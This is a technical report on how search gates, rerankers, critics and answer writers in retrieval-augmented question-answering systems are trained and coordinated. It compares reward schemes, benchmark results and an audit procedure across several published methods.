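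The penalties mostly encourage well-formed output. The rewriter loses 0.5 only if it writes more than four sub-questions, so four searches bring no more penalty than one. The selector loses 1 if it names a passage twice or breaks the required format, and the writer loses 0.5 if its answer is too long. The paper leaves the balance between accuracy and the resources each component uses to future work.

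The model first learns each role by imitating examples. Training then switches to a multi-agent version of PPO, a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the model. A second network, the *critic*, predicts the score from the information available to a role, and training makes outputs that score higher than predicted more likely.

The paper starts with imitation so that the model follows instructions better and has fewer possibilities to explore. Imitation may also help the two parts coordinate, because examples of both roles done well could give them a better starting point before they learn from the shared score. The paper doesn't test this.

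MMOA-RAG reached an F1 score of 48.3 on HotpotQA, 46.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 48.6 on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. The researchers re-implemented the other methods on the same model, and MMOA-RAG beat the best of them by 1.8 to 2.7 points. Joint training added 3.6, 3.4 and 1.9 points over imitation alone. Reinforcement learning would probably have produced some of that gain even without better coordination.

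In a closer test of coordination, the researchers left one role at a time out of the joint training. Training all three together worked best on every dataset. Leaving out the selector did the least harm, and leaving out the writer did the most on AmbigQA. The researchers also built the system without a selector and trained the other two roles together, which lowered scores by only 0.4 points on HotpotQA, 0.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and about 1 on AmbigQA. Removing the rewriter lowered scores more, by about 1.2 to 1.4 points. They explain the selector's small role by saying that the writer learns to ignore irrelevant passages.

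Like Search-R1's score, F1 gives almost no credit for "I don't know", so the system scores higher by guessing when the evidence is missing. Because all three roles share that score as their reward, any fault in it affects the training of all three.

### How a reranker can learn from the final answer

Song and colleagues also trained their reranker and writer on a shared reward. Their method, CoRAG, gives a reward of 1 if the response contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. The writer can learn from this directly, but the reranker needs to know which passages to move up. During training, the writer therefore sees only the top passage, so that passage can take the credit or blame for the answer. Over repeated rounds, each passage builds up a success rate $\bar{l}$. The method then labels the passage as good with probability

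$$p = \alpha + (1 - 2\alpha)\,\bar{l}$$

and trains the reranker to score good passages above bad ones. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, a passage that led to three correct answers in four attempts would count as good 70% of the time. The random element allows for the fact that a few attempts are weak evidence about a passage.

Training the reranker and writer together raised accuracy on PopQA from 65.8% to 71.3%. Training only the reranker gave 66.2%, and training only the writer gave 66.5%. The jointly trained writer still reached 70.1% when paired with the untrained reranker, so most of the gain was in the writer, even though training the writer alone had helped very little. One possible reason is that the changing reranker exposed the writer to a wider range of passages during joint training.

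Song and colleagues see a trade-off, because a writer that can answer well from a poor ranking reduces the reward the reranker gets for improving. Shuffling the passages lowered their writer's accuracy on PopQA by only 0.2 points, which is good for reliability but leaves little for a better ranking to add. The selector in MMOA-RAG seems to have become less important for the same reason. CoRAG, trained only on PopQA, did worse than an earlier method on ASQA (45.8% compared with 47.6%), where answers have to combine several sources.

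### Search faults that an answer score leaves in place

When the same model searches and writes, as in Search-R1, the two roles automatically share the score for the final answer. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined how models search when trained this way. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to match the reference answer exactly, then tested them on seven question-answering benchmarks. They looked for three faults: not searching, repeating a query, and issuing a malformed or empty query.

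With the smaller model, 23.4% of runs had at least one fault. The retrieved text contained the correct answer in 43.2% of the faulty runs and 64.5% of the runs without faults. With the larger model, it contained the correct answer in 37.4% of the faulty runs and 67.9% of the others.

The faults probably don't account for the whole gap. A model is more likely to repeat itself when a question is hard, and a run without a search can never have the answer in its retrieved text, even if the model's stored knowledge was enough. Most runs that didn't find the answer also showed none of these faults, including two thirds of them for the smaller model and about four fifths for the larger one.

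The researchers' remedy, DeSA, splits training into two stages. In stage 1, the model scores 1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the text it retrieved, whatever it then writes. In stage 2, it scores 1 if its final answer exactly matches the correct answer, as in Search-R1. The table gives results for the smaller model.

| Training | Faulty runs | Answer in retrieved text | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
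| Final answer only | 23.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
| DeSA after stage 1 | 14.6% | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| DeSA after stage 2 | 7.0% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

Stage 2 uses the same reward as the model in the top row but ends with far fewer faulty runs. This may be because the answer score has several stable outcomes and stage 1 moves the model closer to a better one, as in the shared-goal game. Alternatively, answer-only training might eventually reach the same result, but more slowly.

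Averaged equally across the seven benchmarks, the smaller model's exact-match score rose from 33.6% with Search-R1 to 36.3% with DeSA, and the larger model's rose from 39.6% to 41.8%. More than half of the smaller model's gain came from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. Without it, the gain was about 1.3 points. The larger model scored slightly worse on Bamboogle with DeSA than with Search-R1, so its gain came from the other benchmarks.

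Mixing the two scores didn't work as well as using them in turn. A smaller model trained in one stage on the average of the two scores reached 35.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest the mixture pulls training in two directions. They also tried subtracting 0.2 in stage 1 for runs with faulty searches, which lowered the final result to 34.7%. The penalty made the model's behaviour more stable but seemed to make it find fewer answers.

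Stage 1 rewarded the model for its searches but not for correct final answers, and the model became worse at answering. After about 50 training steps, its exact-match score dropped abruptly, although its searches kept finding more answers. Starting stage 2 after this drop made training slower and less stable, so a developer has to watch the exact-match score during stage 1 and switch to stage 2 before it falls.

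### Crediting a part with what it changed

A shared reward is often a poor measure of what one part contributed. Writer A in the earlier example gets 85 of 100 questions right with search and 55 right without. If the gate searches for all 100, the shared reward gives credit for 85 searches. But Writer A would have gotten at least 40 of those 85 questions right without search, since 85 and 55 add up to 40 more than the total number of questions.

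A *difference reward* credits a part only with the change its own action made to the team's score. Let $G$ be the team's score, $a_i$ the action of part $i$, $a_{-i}$ the actions of the other parts, and $d_i$ a default action for part $i$. The reward is

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(d_i, a_{-i})$$

For a gate, the natural default is not to search. If $G$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the cost of any search, then a search has an average difference reward of

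$$p_w(x,1) - p_w(x,0) - c$$

Under the earlier rule, a search is worthwhile only if this quantity is positive. Like Kim's routing labels, the method needs paired runs with and without search.

Subtracting the default score makes the reward less noisy but doesn't change which action is best. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the part did, so any action that raises $D_i$ also raises $G$. In the shared-goal game, a gate whose writer never checks would lose 0.15 by searching, the same as under the shared reward. A difference reward can therefore teach the gate its best response more quickly, but it can't move the two parts out of the worse equilibrium.

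Some reinforcement learning methods already separate part of the credit. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question, so if every attempt answers an easy question correctly, none gets an advantage. If some attempts search and others don't, the comparison is similar to a difference reward. If every attempt searches, the comparison can't show whether the search was necessary.

The difference reward leaves another kind of unfairness in place. If a search finds the right passage but the writer misreads it, the answer is wrong with or without the search, so the search gets no credit.

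### Separate scores for the searcher and the writer

Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Divide and Cooperate*, designed a method called DAC to keep the searcher from taking the blame for the writer's mistakes. The searcher chooses the queries and decides when to stop. The writer reads the passages and can either answer or abstain. During training, the retrieved text counts as sufficient if at least one passage contains the exact answer. The two parts then receive these scores:

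| Retrieved text | Writer's response | Searcher's score | Writer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Correct | 0 | 1 |
| Insufficient | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Abstains | 0 | 1 |

A searcher that finds the answer keeps its point even if the writer then gets the answer wrong. It gets no point when the writer's stored knowledge makes up for a failed search. However, it loses its point if the writer abstains when the text is sufficient, because passages that are enough for one writer may not be enough for another. The searcher therefore learns to look for evidence that its own writer can use.

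The paper's later theoretical analysis uses a stricter score that gives the writer a point only for abstaining when the text is insufficient. This would discourage lucky guesses, but also correct answers from stored knowledge.

The searcher receives a score after each search as well. The system runs the writer on everything found so far and calculates the searcher's score, $s_t$, as if the search had ended there. The reward for search $t$ is the change:

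$$r_t = s_t - s_{t-1}$$

Training credits a search with the sum of the rewards from that point on. Because each reward is a change in score, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the final score minus the score just before the search. This is a difference reward in which the default action is to stop before that search.

Suppose a question needs two facts, and the searcher finds one with each of its first two searches and then runs an unnecessary third. Its score is 0 before searching, 0 after the first search, and 1 after the second and third. The rewards are 0, 1 and 0. Adding each search's reward to the ones after it gives the first two searches a credit of 1 each and the third a credit of 0. The first search gets full credit even though it didn't produce an answer by itself, which is right for a question like the one about Malakoff. But a useless first search would have received the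 same credit, so the method still can't identify every wasted search.

DAC mainly trains the searcher to find evidence, not to decide whether it is needed. Even if the writer already knows the capital of France, the searcher can score only by retrieving a passage that names Paris. Searching doesn't lower its score, although it can run at most four searches. For the question about the president in 2075, the writer would score by abstaining, but the searcher would get 0 whether it stopped at once or used all four searches. DAC might therefore prevent the confident answer but not the wasted searches.

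### Why the writer abstains too much

Rewarding the writer for abstaining can make it abstain too often. If many searches fail during training, the writer can score well by abstaining whenever the passages look imperfect, even when they contain the answer. The searcher then gets no credit for good passages that the writer rejects, which holds back its training.

Park and colleagues explain this with a leader-follower game of the kind Mahmood used for providers and users. The writer leads by choosing a threshold $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Every set of sufficient passages has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and the writer answers if the difficulty is no higher than $\theta$. One hypothetical searcher responds with sufficient passages that the writer will accept. Another, an adversary, responds with sufficient passages that the writer will reject if it can find any. The writer's payoff is then

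$$U(\theta) = \alpha(1-\theta) + \beta + \gamma c\,\mathbb{1}[\theta = 1]$$

Here $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the weights that training gives to insufficient text, easy sufficient text and hard sufficient text. The number $c$ is the chance that the writer answers correctly from the hardest sufficient text, and $\mathbb{1}[\theta = 1]$ is 1 if the threshold $\theta$ is 1 and 0 otherwise.

Raising the threshold from 0 to, say, 0.5 lowers the writer's score because it answers more often on insufficient text. Nothing offsets this loss, because the adversary can still offer harder passages. The best threshold is therefore either 0 or 1, and it is 1 only if $\gamma c$ is greater than $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.3 and the writer can answer the hardest examples 60% of the time, their weight $\gamma$ must be above 0.5. Without any hard examples, $\gamma$ is 0, and the writer accepts only the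 easiest text.

The game is an extreme case, since a writer with a threshold of 1 never abstains at all. A revised version of the paper adds a more realistic analysis, in which each kind of text covers a range of difficulties and the best threshold can lie in between. At such a threshold,

$$\beta c_H f_H + \gamma c_S f_S = \alpha f_I$$

The three $f$ terms measure how common each kind of text is at that level of difficulty: ordinary sufficient text, added hard text and insufficient text. $c_H$ and $c_S$ are the writer's chances of answering correctly from the two kinds of sufficient text. The left side is the gain from answering slightly harder questions, and the right side is the loss from no longer abstaining on some insufficient text. Park and colleagues prove that giving hard examples more weight never lowers the best threshold. The proof assumes that the writer's skill at answering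 stays the same, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the best threshold.

The researchers had no adversarial searcher, so they made hard examples by adding noise to text that was sufficient to answer the question. They searched with the original question, excluded any passages the writer already had, and added three of the lowest-ranked passages from the top 15. The writer then had to find the answer among more text. During training without these examples, the writer was considerably less likely to answer when the text was sufficient.

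Low-ranked passages are fairly mild distractors, so a convincing passage about the wrong person might still mislead a writer trained this way.

### How much DAC's separate scores helped

Park and colleagues tested DAC on the same seven benchmarks as Wang and colleagues. In the original version of the DAC paper, they trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, for each part. In the revised version, they retrained all the weights of one model that played both parts. The table shows average exact-match scores for the revised version and for the best of four Search-R1 variants. The middle row gives the score when DAC's writer answered from the passages that Search-R1 had retrieved.

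| System | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| DAC's writer with Search-R1's passages | 41.0% | 46.8% |
| DAC | 42.3% | 47.2% |

With Qwen2.5, better writing and better searching each contributed about half of the 2.7-point gain. With Qwen3, the gain was smaller, and three quarters of it came from better writing. In the original version, which trained far fewer weights, DAC's lead over Search-R1 was only 0.2 points with Qwen2.5 and 1.0 with Qwen3.

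The original version also tested the parts of the method separately, using Qwen2.5. The table shows how each change affected the average score. In the right-hand column, another language model judged whether an answer was correct, which allows for differences in wording.

| Change to DAC | Exact match | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Score the searcher on the final answer | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Score the searcher only on sufficiency | −2.2 | −2.8 |
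| Leave out the added hard examples | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Leave out the reward after each search | −1.3 | −3.4 |

The top row is the most direct comparison between separate credit and a score based on the final answer, and the difference is small. Scoring the searcher only on sufficiency, with no input from the writer, was clearly worse. That version improved quickly and then declined, which the researchers attribute to a fixed measure of sufficiency that no longer matched the writer as it changed. The searcher's score therefore seems to need some information about the writer, but it matters less whether that information comes from the writer's answers or its abstentions.

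Rewarding each search mattered more than the choice between those two scores. This suggests that much of the difficulty is telling which searches helped, not only dividing credit between the searcher and the writer.

Using separate adapters for the two parts also helped a little. The average exact-match score was 39.8% for Qwen2.5 and 46.6% for Qwen3 with separate adapters, compared with 38.5% and 45.2% with a single shared one. But the highest scores came from the revised version, in which one model handled both parts and all its weights were trained. A developer can therefore choose separate scores and separate weights independently.

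The main results don't measure abstention, because the researchers made the writer answer every question during testing. The writer had still learned to recognise cases in which it was likely to be wrong. With Qwen2.5, it was right on 12.9% of the questions on which it would have abstained, compared with 47.7% of the others. For Qwen3, the figures were 10.9% and 53.8%. But the training questions all had answers, so an insufficient result meant only that the search had missed something. DAC's performance on questions with no answer is unknown.

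### Learned scores, whole runs and single queries

DAC uses hand-designed scores for a searcher and a writer. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a separate score for each component of a system, which could include search tools, language models and ordinary classifiers. The aim is for an output with a higher local score to also lead to a better final result.

To learn these scores, Optimas runs the system up to one component and samples two outputs from it. It runs the rest of the system several times from each output and records which one leads to better results on average. A language model learns to give the better output a higher score. For a search gate, the two outputs could be "search" and "don't search", and the procedure would resemble Kim's paired runs, with repeated trials to reduce the effect of chance.

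Optimas then improves one component at a time against its local score. It keeps a change only if the whole system does better on a small set of test questions. After each change, it collects a few new comparisons and updates the local scores, since a gate's best choice may change when the writer does. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 11.92% across five systems, including one that answers multi-step questions.

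The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this process reaches a point where no change to a single component would improve the result. But that is also true of the worse equilibrium in the shared-goal game, so Optimas could get stuck there even with accurate local scores.

SysDPO, a method from 2025, applies preference optimisation to complete runs instead of scoring the components separately. Training makes every component's output in the preferred run more likely. This could in principle help with the shared-goal game, because one of the compared runs might include both a search and a check. But training can only reinforce such a run if the system sometimes produces one, and a single preference between two long runs doesn't show which step made the difference.

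To stop search agents from looking up harmful material, SafeSearch, also from 2025, scores each query as well as the final response. The paper reports a fall in harmfulness of about 70%. With the query score, an unsafe search lowers the gate's reward even when the writer refuses to use the results. The score is less likely to help when the query is harmless and the writer adds the dangerous details from stored knowledge, as some models did in An and colleagues' tests.

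### What each method requires

Most of these methods need access to a model's weights. A developer who rents a writer from another company usually can't train it, which rules out MMOA-RAG, CoRAG, DeSA and DAC in their published form. Optimas is more flexible because it can also adjust prompts, settings and the choice of model. Another option is s3, an earlier method that trains only the search side and leaves the writer as it is.

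In Park and colleagues' tests, the language-model judge rated 48.9% of s3's answers correct with Qwen2.5 and 48.8% with Qwen3, compared with 52.7% and 57.4% for DAC. But s3 did better than DAC on Natural Questions with Qwen2.5, by 64.5% to 60.2%, and nearly matched it on TriviaQA with both models. It trailed DAC most on questions that need several steps. The comparison may be unfair to s3, because the researchers replaced its usual answer score with exact matching and found that training then improved it little.

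All of these methods also need a score that reflects what the user wants. The question-answering methods mostly compare the response with a reference answer, which works for names and dates but not for long reports. Checking whether a passage contains the answer is even less reliable. If the answer is "1962", any passage containing that year counts as sufficient, even one about something else. Unanswerable questions usually have no reference answer, so a developer would have to label them separately and give the system credit for abstaining.

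None of the question-answering scores includes a realistic penalty for searching. MMOA-RAG applies a penalty only from the fifth sub-question onwards, and CoRAG, DeSA and DAC apply none. A developer who wants fewer unnecessary searches could subtract a search penalty from the shared score. Penalizing the gate alone would bring back the private-cost game if the gate's reward for a correct answer were too small to offset the penalty.

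A gate trained on difference rewards depends on its writer, just as one trained on Kim's labels does. Joint training lets each part adapt as the other changes during training, but the resulting parts are adapted to each other. The search side seems to be the more dependent of the two. CoRAG's writer kept most of its advantage with a stock reranker, and DAC's writer did better than Search-R1's with the same passages, but CoRAG's reranker was of little use to other writers. A developer who expects to change one part would probably lose less by replacing the search side and keeping the trained writer.

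## Changes to the running system: evidence checks, feedback and audits

A developer who can't retrain the writer can still add a component that filters the retrieved text before the writer receives it. The gate can also use the writer's draft to help decide whether to search again.

### Choosing passages for the writer

*SIRAG* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds two small models to a writer and leaves the writer unchanged. The Decision Maker, a search gate, either issues a new query or stops at each step. The Knowledge Selector reads the passages from each search and keeps only the useful ones. When the Decision Maker stops, the writer answers from all the passages the Selector has kept.

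The writer is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the added agents have only 0.5 billion parameters. They first imitate solutions from the larger model and then learn by reinforcement. For each training question, the system explores a tree of possible runs, in which the Decision Maker has to try both searching and stopping at the top level. A stronger language model also judges every action. Action $a_t$, taken in situation $s_t$, receives the credit

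$$r(s_t, a_t) = \alpha R + \beta\, r_{\text{judge}}(s_t, a_t)$$

where $R$ is 1 if the run ends in a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, and the judge's score lies between 0 and 1.

The judge is meant to separate good actions from lucky ones, but this works only if $\beta$ is large enough relative to $\alpha$. Suppose both weights are 0.5. A pointless search that the judge scores at 0.2 gets a credit of 0.6 if the final answer is right, while a sensible search scored at 0.8 gets only 0.4 if the writer then gets the answer wrong. In single runs, the sensible search gets more credit only when $\beta$ is above about 1.67 times $\alpha$. Exploring several runs per question should reduce the problem, because luck averages out.

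The table shows accuracy in percent.

| System | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 31.6 | 35.4 | 43.3 | 24.3 | 33.7 |
| Standard RAG | 27.3 | 42.1 | 50.8 | 30.0 | 37.6 |
| Query-Writer | 32.3 | 36.8 | 53.1 | 30.5 | 38.2 |
| Self-RAG | 35.9 | 45.5 | 50.4 | 31.5 | 40.8 |
| SIRAG | 45.2 | 54.7 | 51.7 | 33.3 | 46.2 |

The paper's text gives SIRAG's average as 48.23%, but the four results average 46.2%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, standard retrieval made the writer less accurate than no search at all, while SIRAG raised its accuracy by 13.6 points. On Natural Questions, SIRAG was only 0.9 points better than standard retrieval, and a system that rewrites queries did better than both. None of the tests removes one agent and keeps the other, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better decisions to search and how much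 from better passages.

SIRAG mainly addresses the mismatch between what a search ranks highly and what the writer can use. It requires extra model calls at every step and separate training for the agents, though 100 questions from each dataset were enough in this study. It also creates a new way to fail, because the Selector can discard the only passage that contains the answer. Training without the tree and the judge was unstable and sometimes left the agents worse than imitation alone had, but both were removed at once, so either might account for the difference.

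The paper calls the framework plug-and-play because the writer needs no changes, but it tests the agents with only one writer, and they may need retraining for another.

### Hiding misleading details

Dropping a whole passage can waste good evidence. *From Extraction to Deduction*, a 2026 ICML paper, points out that a passage can contain both useful background and a wrong answer, which writers tend to copy. In its Critic-Reasoner framework, the Critic therefore masks only misleading details, such as names, and the writer, called the Reasoner, deduces the answer from what remains.

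In an earlier example, a sentence wrongly named David Nutter as the director of a little-known film. An ideal Critic would mask his name and keep any surrounding details about the cast or plot. The writer would then have to identify the director from those details, other passages or stored knowledge.

The framework trains the two roles to work together, first on worked examples and then by preference optimisation. On benchmarks built to mislead, such as ConFiQA, the paper reports a 25.99% gain in accuracy over its baselines when the evidence conflicts. It is unclear from the abstract whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. From a baseline of 50%, a relative gain would bring accuracy to about 63%, and a percentage-point gain would bring it to about 76%.

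This addresses distracting passages more directly than SIRAG does, but it adds a pass over all the retrieved text before every answer. It also seems to need access to the writer's weights, which rules out most rented models. The Critic can mask a correct answer too. This risk is probably highest for facts that have changed since training, because a model that learned the old fact may treat the new one as an error.

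### Using the writer's draft to decide whether to search

Both of these designs send information from the search to the writer. *Test-time Corpus Feedback* (Rathee, V and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that send it back. It defines feedback as any signal from the retrieval, ranking or writing stage that a system uses to improve its query, its set of documents or the text it gives the writer. A signal from the writing stage can give the gate information that was not available before the first search.

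The simplest such signal is uncertainty. One method in the survey, FLARE, searches when the probability of a token in the draft falls below a threshold. Another, Rowen, checks whether answers agree across languages and models. Rathee and colleagues object that models can be consistently wrong. They also distinguish relevant text from sufficient text, and credit SIM-RAG with testing for sufficiency.

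*Knowing You Don't Know* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents SIM-RAG, a system built around a component also called the Critic, though this one is a search gate. The writer first drafts an answer and a rationale without searching. The Critic reads the question, the draft, the rationale and any retrieved text, then accepts or rejects the draft. The user gets the answer once the Critic accepts it. After a rejection, the system discards the draft, the writer's model issues a query, and the writer tries again with the new passages added. This repeats until the Critic accepts a draft or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

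This reverses the order of moves in the earlier games, since the gate now receives the writer's draft answer before it chooses. Discarding the rejected draft is sensible, given the evidence that models tend to stick to an answer they have already stated.

To train the Critic, the system drafts an answer to each training question before searching and after each round of searching, up to a fixed limit, and compares each draft with the known answer. In one of the paper's examples, the drafts are wrong after no searches and after one, right after two, and wrong again after three because the extra text is distracting. This gives four training examples, labelled Reject, Reject, Accept and Reject. The method extends the paired runs described earlier to several rounds, but its labels record whether the draft was correct, not whether the evidence was sufficient. A lucky guess is therefore labelled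 Accept, while a wrong answer caused by misreading a good passage is labelled Reject, which triggers another search.

With GPT-4 as the writer and a 2.85-billion-parameter Critic, SIM-RAG gave these shares of exactly matching answers:

| System | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 59.6% | 27.5% | 23.7% |
| One search | 60.3% | 35.7% | 28.7% |
| SIM-RAG | 77.5% | 39.8% | 46.1% |

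Some of the gain may come from searching more than once rather than from knowing when to stop. The comparison doesn't include a GPT-4 system that always runs a fixed number of searches, such as three. With Llama 3 as the writer, SIM-RAG again did best on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but Auto-RAG, which fine-tunes the writer model itself, beat it on 2WikiMultiHopQA by 38.8% to 34.1%.

The Critic doesn't have to be a strong model, but it needs its own training. When Yang and colleagues replaced a 783-million-parameter Critic with GPT-4 judging its own drafts, results were similar on TriviaQA but much worse on the two datasets with multi-step questions. They suspect that GPT-4 accepts too many wrong drafts. The small Critic can't answer such questions well itself (a model of the same kind, fine-tuned on HotpotQA, scored only 14.7%), so judging a draft seems easier than writing one.

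The Critic still makes many mistakes. On HotpotQA, 63.9% of its verdicts were correct rejections and 13.6% were correct acceptances, which leaves about 22% wrong if these figures are shares of all verdicts. In a test on 500 HotpotQA questions with up to six rounds, the system got about 30% right. With a perfect Critic, which always recognised a correct draft, it would have reached 47.2%. Better decisions about when to stop could therefore raise the score by up to 17 points, but they could not help with more than half of the questions, because no round produced a correct draft for them.

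SIM-RAG addresses poor coordination because the gate learns which of this writer's drafts to accept. Its main drawback is repetition, since every rejection leads to another query, search, draft and verdict. With a limit of four rounds, 10,000 training questions would take about 40,000 drafts. SIM-RAG also introduces false rejections, which waste a search and can replace a correct draft with a wrong one.

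Yang and colleagues warn that the Critic may need retraining if the writer or the search engine changes. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) provides some evidence for this from a test that attached the published Critic to Search-R1 and ran 200 questions. The Critic turned eight right answers into wrong ones and corrected none. The pilot was small, but the direction of the result is clear enough to discourage reusing a Critic untested.

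### More informative messages

An Accept or Reject verdict gives the system little guidance on what to do next. *CRITIC-R1* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes the feedback from external critics in general as coarse-grained. In *S2G-RAG* (2026), a judge lists the missing information whenever the evidence is insufficient, and the system builds its next query from that list. For the Malakoff question, the list after one search might be "the territory that contains Philipsburg". The paper reports better scores on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA with two search engines.

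A writer's abstention could carry the same kind of information by showing whether only the writer lacks the answer or nobody has it. SIM-RAG does not make this distinction. All its training questions have answers, so for the question about the president in 2075, the best it could do is reject every draft, use up all its rounds and abstain. A message with separate values for *missing evidence* and *no answer exists* would avoid those searches. It would also make a new error possible, because a writer that mistakes a recent event for a future one would stop the search that could correct it.

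### Sending searches through a gateway

When a developer switches on a model provider's built-in search, one company supplies the component that decides whether to search, the search engine and the model that writes the answer, and the developer sees little of what passes between them. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative used at the delivery company DoorDash. In Decoupled Search Grounding (DSG), the model sends its query to a gateway, which runs the search and returns numbered results with titles and web addresses.

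The gateway first looks for a stored result for the same query. If there is none, it turns the query into a vector and looks for a stored query that is similar enough. If it finds no match, it calls an outside search company, and tries the next one on its list if the first fails. Developers can see the queries, sources and costs, and can adjust the search company, the number of results and how long stored results remain valid. They can also replace the writer without changing the search, which makes it much easier to tell which of the two caused a problem.

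But the model still decides whether to search, so a gateway doesn't correct bad decisions. It may also change how often the model searches. In DoorDash's test on general shopping queries, Gemini Flash searched on 22.5% of queries with Google's built-in search and on 23.2% to 26.9% through the gateway, depending on the search provider. The difference could partly reflect variation between runs.

The public tests forced a search for every question and used five models released in 2024 and 2025. The table gives average accuracy, then search cost per 1,000 questions.

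| Test | No search | Built-in search | DSG with BrightData | DSG with Serper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.8% | 87.7%, $20.00 | 86.1%, $1.80 | 83.3%, $0.67 |
| FreshQA (changing facts) | 56.4% | 72.6%, $20.00 | 68.0%, $1.86 | 67.3%, $0.66 |

For changing facts, the gateway scored 4.6 to 5.3 points lower than built-in search, losing about 30% of what built-in search had added. The loss with BrightData ranged from 1.8 points for GPT-4o-mini to 7.8 for GPT-4o. The researchers turned off the reuse of stored results for similar queries in these tests, so outdated results from that store can't explain the loss. They suggest that the providers' own search may have fresher indexes or closer integration with the model.

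In normal use, a gateway that stores results could return the wrong page if its matching threshold is too loose. For example, a query about this year's champion is very similar to one about last year's. The savings also depend on how often people repeat queries. Replaying the same 500 questions produced a match 99.4% of the time and cut the average delay from 4.6 to 1.5 seconds. With Serper, the match rate was only 14.9% on DoorDash's general shopping queries and 1.7% on rare ones.

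Built-in search sometimes also changed how the writer answered. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 had instructions to give only the answer, but with built-in search, 78.1% of its responses began with a phrase like "Based on the search results". The typical response grew from 13 characters to 353. Of the responses that failed to match the reference exactly, 62.3% still contained the right answer. Anyone judging search by exact matching would have wrongly concluded that it does this writer a lot of harm.

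### Auditing the gate and the writer together

An audit shows whether the system needs the changes described so far, and which part to change first. The procedure below is this report's own, but it draws on methods from several of the studies.

The developer runs the same questions three times, once with search forced off, once with it forced on, and once with the gate choosing. The set should include unanswerable questions. The two forced runs sort the questions much as Kim's labels do, except that the audit should split NO_SEARCH into questions where searching makes the answer worse and questions where it only wastes money. If the writer gets a question wrong both with and without search, no gate can help, and the developer should work on the search engine or the writer. When one model plays both roles, the prompt should stay as similar as possible across the three runs, because removing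 the search tool may change how the model answers.

The next step is to repeat the runs with a different writer, because a search that helps one writer may not help another. In Aboah Boateng and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, forcing a search through BrightData raised GPT-4o-mini's share of exact matches from 29.3% to 41.0% but lowered GPT-4o's from 38.1% to 37.4%. The two models resemble the invented writers A and B from an earlier section, although GPT-4o's score for word overlap rose slightly, so some of the difference may come from how it worded its answers.

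Correctness, abstention and cost need separate scores. In an invented example, a developer tests 800 answerable and 200 unanswerable questions and requires at least 85% on every test. The gate is scored on whether it searches when the writer can't answer from stored knowledge and skips the search when the writer can.

| Test (invented figures) | Result | Passes 85%? |
|---|---|---|
| Gate alone: makes the right choice by its own labels | 95% | Yes |
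| Writer alone: correct when given a passage with the answer | 95% | Yes |
| Writer alone: abstains on unanswerable questions, no text | 90% | Yes |
| Pair: correct on answerable questions | 92.5% | Yes |
| Pair: abstains on unanswerable questions | 33% | No |

The gate searches for nearly all the unanswerable questions because the writer can't answer them, which is correct by its labels. The writer then receives text that looks relevant, and with such text it abstains only 30% of the time. Nobody had tested it on that combination. The three runs, again with invented figures, reveal the problem:

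| Run (invented figures) | Correct, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Right overall | Searches per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search off | 50% | 90% | 58% | 0 |
| Search on | 90% | 30% | 78% | 100 |
| Gate chooses | 92.5% | 33% | 80.6% | 59 |

The gate beats both fixed policies on overall score, but that score hides its failure to abstain on unanswerable questions. The abstention column shows that searching causes this failure. One repair is a gate that recognises unanswerable questions and skips the search, which would restore abstention to about 90%. Another is to keep the same gate and have the writer abstain on 85% of these questions even with retrieved text, which would bring the pair up to the required level. If new instructions are enough to make the writer do this, the second repair is probably easier. A sufficiency check before answering, as in the earlier section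 on abstention, might also work.

The audit can also detect the trap in the shared-goal game if one of the alternative writers checks its evidence. Running that writer with search forced on tests the combination that tuning either part on its own would not reach.

### What a real audit found

Luo tested parts of this procedure on Search-R1, keeping the model, search engine and prompts fixed and changing only the point at which it stopped searching. On 200 HotpotQA questions, 27.3% of Search-R1's searches were made when a separate test prompt could already extract the correct answer from the text so far. A perfect stopping rule would have raised accuracy from 46.5% to 51.5%, or removed a quarter of the searches without losing any correct answers.

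A better judge of when to stop searching didn't necessarily make a better system. Luo trained a judge on yes-or-no labels, which raised its average precision, a measure of how well it ranks good stopping points above bad ones, from 0.732 to 0.828. But when the judge controlled the system, the average number of searches fell from 2.6 to 1.4, and accuracy fell from 36.5% to 31.5%.

The first decision to stop ends the run, so the risk of stopping too early grows with the number of searches a question needs. Suppose a judge wrongly stops 10% of the time when the evidence is insufficient, and that its errors are independent. On a question that needs three searches, it has three chances to make this error, so it will stop too early on about 27% of such questions ($1 - 0.9^3$). A test that scores each decision separately would show only the 10% error rate.

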